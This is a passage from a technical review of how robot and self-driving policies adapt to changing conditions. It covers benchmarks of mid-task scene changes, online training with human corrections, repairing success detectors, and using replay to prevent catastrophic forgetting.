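These shares are upper limits, since a new policy may handle the closure badly. Longer training can improve the policy but leaves less time to use it. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that research on changing environments has usually ignored the time training takes, by assuming that the environment changes between attempts rather than as real time passes. Suppose one day of training brings half of the possible improvement and three days bring 80%. Multiplying the improvement by the share of the condition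 that remains after training gives the benefit of each option. If the condition lasts four days, one day of training is better, with a benefit of 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.38 compared with 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20 for three days. If it lasts 60 days, three days of training are better, with a benefit of 0.76 compared with 0.49.

Slow updates are more useful when conditions recur. If a market closes the street for two hours every Saturday, an update that takes just under a week misses the first closure but can help with the other 51 that year. An update that takes eight days misses the first two. The car also has to recognise when the closure applies, or it will avoid the street all week. And the policy has to retain what it learned through every update in between, which is harder for conditions such as snow that may not return for nine months.

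R also varies. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after an audible or vibrating alert, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or looking at another task. Where the average time was longer, times also varied more, so a system that allows just enough time for the average distracted driver will give many others too little time. For driverless taxis, R includes the time spent waiting in the queue for remote staff, as in the San Francisco blackout.

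### How policies cope without help

Until a correction takes effect, a robot has to rely on what its policy can already do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LIBERO-MAX* by changing a simulated scene mid-task. They ran each case twice, with the same task, instruction, starting position and random seed. In the Base run, they changed nothing. In the Dynamic run, the robot repeated its Base actions exactly until its gripper came near a chosen object. The simulator then made one lasting change, and the policy had to carry on.

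This design separates failures that follow the change from those that would have happened anyway. The 8,000 pairs of runs covered eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs each: moving the target object, moving its destination, shifting the camera, changing the lighting, adding noise to the images, altering the scene's appearance, adding distracting objects and inserting an obstacle.

The change lowered the success rates of all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2 had the highest success rate in both conditions, falling from 80.3% to 66.9%. With the change, it failed in 1,336 cases that it had previously solved and succeeded in 264 that it had previously failed. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, from 26.1% to 15.0%, but only because its success rate was already low. It failed in 56.1% of the cases it had solved without the change, compared with 20.8% for MolmoAct2.

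Moving the target reduced performance the most for eleven of the policies. New lighting and a new visual style usually had much smaller effects, though image noise cut one policy's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

To find out whether the timing of a change matters, Zhang and colleagues also gave three policies the shifted camera view from the start:

| Policy | Original view | New view from the start | New view partway through |
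|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did better when the view changed partway through, probably because they had already made progress in the familiar view. For X-VLA and π0.5, most of the difficulty therefore came from the new view itself. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded with either view throughout and failed when the view changed during the task.

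Policies usually plan several actions at once, so they may briefly follow an outdated plan after a change. Looking at the scene more often did not solve this. Across 18 settings for four policies, success rates remained 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower after a change than without one. X-VLA's success rate after a change fell from 39.2% when it carried out 16 actions between looks to 10.8% when it carried out two.

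The policies did not learn or receive corrections during these runs. *LIBERO-MAX* therefore shows how much performance a robot may lose in changed conditions while it waits for help, but not how quickly it could learn from a correction.

### Shortening the delay

Many methods collect a batch of corrections and then retrain the policy. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system that does both at the same time. While the robot works and a person occasionally takes over, other computers train the policy on the latest recordings. They release a new version after every five successful attempts, and the robot switches to it between attempts.

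TIDE labels each stretch of 50 actions by whether the person or the policy carried it out, and discards stretches that contain actions by both. The policy learns from both kinds of stretch and their labels. When the robot works alone, TIDE always sets the label to "human", much as RECAP sets its label to "positive". TIDE also discards every attempt that the operator does not confirm as a success.

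In one task, a two-armed robot had to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder. The 41 attempts that TIDE kept lasted about 22 minutes in total, and a person steered for 48 seconds of that. At the training speed Gu and colleagues report, five attempts of average length take just over six minutes to process. The whole session took less than an hour on eight GPUs, whereas one round of RECAP's retraining takes about 200 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on eight GPUs.

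Gu and colleagues compared TIDE with a policy that stayed fixed while people corrected it and then received the same amount of training. In 20 attempts per task, the two succeeded equally often on the bit task. TIDE had one more success on each of two towel tasks and two more at packing a chain into a box. Updating the policy during the session therefore improved it sooner but made little difference to its final performance.

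TIDE also made more progress on all four tasks than a policy trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations. The comparison does not account for the time the operator spent watching.

Conditions stayed the same throughout each session, so the experiment demonstrates a short D but not adaptation to a changing environment. Gu and colleagues did not test whether the robot kept what it had learned over a longer period. A company that tests each new version before using it would have to add the testing time to D.

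Some systems can adjust even faster without human help. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) describes a controller that summarises its recent observations with a small network and continually updates only that network's output weights. In two simulated control tasks, it adapted within a few control steps to sudden changes in friction and other disturbances, including changes in the middle of an attempt. A machine can detect these changes from its own movement, but it would need other information to learn that a street will be closed until noon.

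### When the success detector goes out of date

A robot that learns from its own trials needs each one labeled as a success or failure. In RECAP, a person provides the labels. Other systems use a success detector, a network that predicts from camera images whether the task is complete. If the detector becomes unreliable when the environment changes, the policy learns the wrong behavior from incorrect labels, and faster learning only makes this happen sooner.

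Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, explain how such errors reach the policy. In a simple version of their setup, the value function trains towards

y = r + γ · (1 − d) · Q(s′, a′)

where r is 1 if the detector reports success and 0 otherwise, d is 1 if the attempt ends, γ is 0.97, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the next step. Suppose a robot is pushing a sweet towards a target and has stopped short, in a position with a value of 0.3. The correct result is 0 + 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.29. If a new shadow makes the detector report success, r and d are both 1 and the result is 1. The robot then learns that stopping short is as good as finishing, and further training strengthens the mistake. If the detector instead misses real successes, the robot has less reason to repeat them.

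To repair the detector, EvoHIL uses images from moments when the operator confirmed success as positive examples and all other images as provisional negative ones. The detector's own reports never count as positive examples, so it can't learn from its false alarms as if they were successes. A retrained detector must score at least 92% on held-out images, and even then the detector in use moves only a tenth of the way towards it. This protects against sudden errors but makes D longer. The system also leaves rewards already in its memory unchanged, including any wrong ones from before the repair.

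The researchers tested this on two tasks, changing the scene twice during training on each. The table shows how well each detector agreed with the operator's confirmations by the end, on a scale where 50% is chance:

| Task | Original detector | Updated detector |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a sweet | about 46% | about 96% |
| Stowing a medicine box | about 40% | about 91% |

On the medicine box task, the updated detector's agreement fell to about 65% after one scene change, then recovered. Unlike *LIBERO-MAX*, this experiment involves real change during learning. However, the agreement measure is weak because an image of a real success counts as a failure if the operator did not confirm it, and because the test images could include some that the detector had trained on.

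Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% of attempts at pushing the sweet and 73% of attempts at stowing the box, compared with 70% and 47% without the detector updates. This comparison shows that learning with an outdated detector led to a worse policy, but it doesn't show that the policy got steadily worse as it trained.

In EvoHIL's main lighting tests, the policy was trained before the lighting changed. A separate program altered the lighting in recorded images, and the policy trained on both these and the originals. Across six tasks, EvoHIL then succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts under new lighting, while the best alternative on each task succeeded in 32% to 87%. The comparison favours EvoHIL because only it trained on the altered images. Altering 8,000 images from one camera also took 6.8 hours on one GPU, which is too long to help with a change that lasts an afternoon.

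*Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) presents ARHI, which updates a reward model. Unlike a success detector, which only judges the outcome at the end, this model also scores progress during the task. ARHI keeps the underlying large vision-language model fixed and uses occasional human interventions to adjust a small part on top of it.

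On six real-robot tasks, ARHI reduced human effort by 28.0% and the performance drop under changed conditions by 47.6%. A reduction of that size would, for example, turn another method's 20-percentage-point drop into one of about 10.5 points. These results support updating the reward along with the policy, but they don't show how long the reward model takes to recover after a change.

### Forgetting older skills

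Because a policy's skills share the same parameters, training on recent corrections can erase older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, measured this with π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks. On five tasks that the policy did badly, they collected expert demonstrations starting from the moment when it first became uncertain. They then trained the policy on these recoveries in several ways. The table shows success rates for the best version from each training run:

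| Training | All ten tasks | Five tasks with recoveries | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Recoveries only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries only, with very small updates | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recoveries only, with very small updates and a penalty for changing important parameters | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Recoveries and old data from the same five tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
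| Recoveries and old data from all ten tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| Recoveries and all the old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Ordinary demonstrations and all the old data | 60.2% | 33.2% | 87.2% |

Training on recoveries alone did the most harm on the tasks they came from, where successes fell from 80 in 250 attempts to one. The recoveries begin partway through a task, so the policy may have lost the ability to start one. Mixing the same recoveries with old data raised overall success to 72.4%, while an equal number of ordinary demonstrations barely helped. This is good evidence that help at difficult moments improves a policy more than extra demonstrations do, provided that training also preserves the policy's existing skills.

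The penalty in the fourth row comes from a method called elastic weight consolidation, which adds this term to the training loss:

λ · Σ_j F_j · (θ_j − θ_0,j)²

Here θ_0,j is the old value of parameter j, θ_j is its new value, F_j estimates how much the old skills depend on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty and the very small updates both preserved the old skills, but mainly by keeping the policy from learning much.

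### Replaying old data

Mixing old data into new training is called replay, and it works on real robots too. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught the π0.5 model five one-armed tasks in sequence, using demonstrations instead of corrections. Without replay, the average score at the end was 31.4 out of 100, and the score for the second task, hanging up a cup, had fallen to zero. With replay, the average was 97.2. On five two-armed tasks, replay raised the average from 38.3 to 97.2.

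Keeping 20% of the old data and using it for one training batch in five helped prevent forgetting. Keeping only 2% worked almost as well, but using old data for only one batch in 20 led to substantial forgetting. Using it for half the batches preserved old skills best but made new ones harder to learn.

The alternative is to retrain an earlier version of the model on all the data, as RECAP does in each round. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the same total number of training steps and got average scores of 82.6 on the one-armed tasks and 83.2 on the two-armed ones. Most of the difference from replay on the one-armed tasks came from pressing a button, where full retraining scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. Each method was trained only once, so the result doesn't show that replay is generally better.

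Adding the fifth task took 5,000 training steps with replay, compared with 24,000 for retraining on all five. Full retraining keeps the policy from drifting, but it takes too long for short-lived conditions.

Replay may need very little data if a model has been extensively pretrained. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points on earlier simulated tasks when they replayed 2% of the old data, while smaller models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. Zhu and colleagues warn that such tests can underestimate forgetting, because the tasks are similar to one another and may have appeared in the pretraining data. In both studies, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply without any replay.

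After only a few steps of further training, the pretrained models also recovered skills they seemed to have forgotten. This could shorten D when conditions recur. A robot that has lost its ability to handle snow by the second winter may need far less training to regain it than it needed the first time, although somebody still has to notice the loss and supply the data.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Expert Replay* that even when a robot keeps a small store of old examples, an old instruction could trigger a goal it had learned more recently. For example, a robot that has just learned to put cups in the sink might do so even when told to put a cup on the shelf. To address this, they kept a frozen copy of the previous policy, gave it old instructions with new camera images, and trained the new policy to respond as the copy did. This reduced forgetting in simulation without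 storing any more old data.

The same compromise between old and new arises in driving. *VLM-C4L* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained an object detector on images with glare and fog while replaying 10,000 ordinary road images. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100, rose from 14.6 to 32.5 in glare and from 16.7 to 30.7 in fog, but fell from 36.4 to 34.7 on ordinary scenes. The team chose replay partly because penalty methods such as elastic weight consolidation must process the whole dataset after each new task, which can take 48 to 72 hours on eight GPUs. All the images came from fixed collections, so driving conditions did not change while the detector was learning.

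In these replay experiments, the old data remained correct, but it may not if the environment has changed. When a city permanently turns a car lane into a cycle path, a car trained on old recordings of that street still learns how to brake and merge, but it also learns to drive in what is now the cycle path. Engineers would have to remove or relabel those recordings before replaying the old data.
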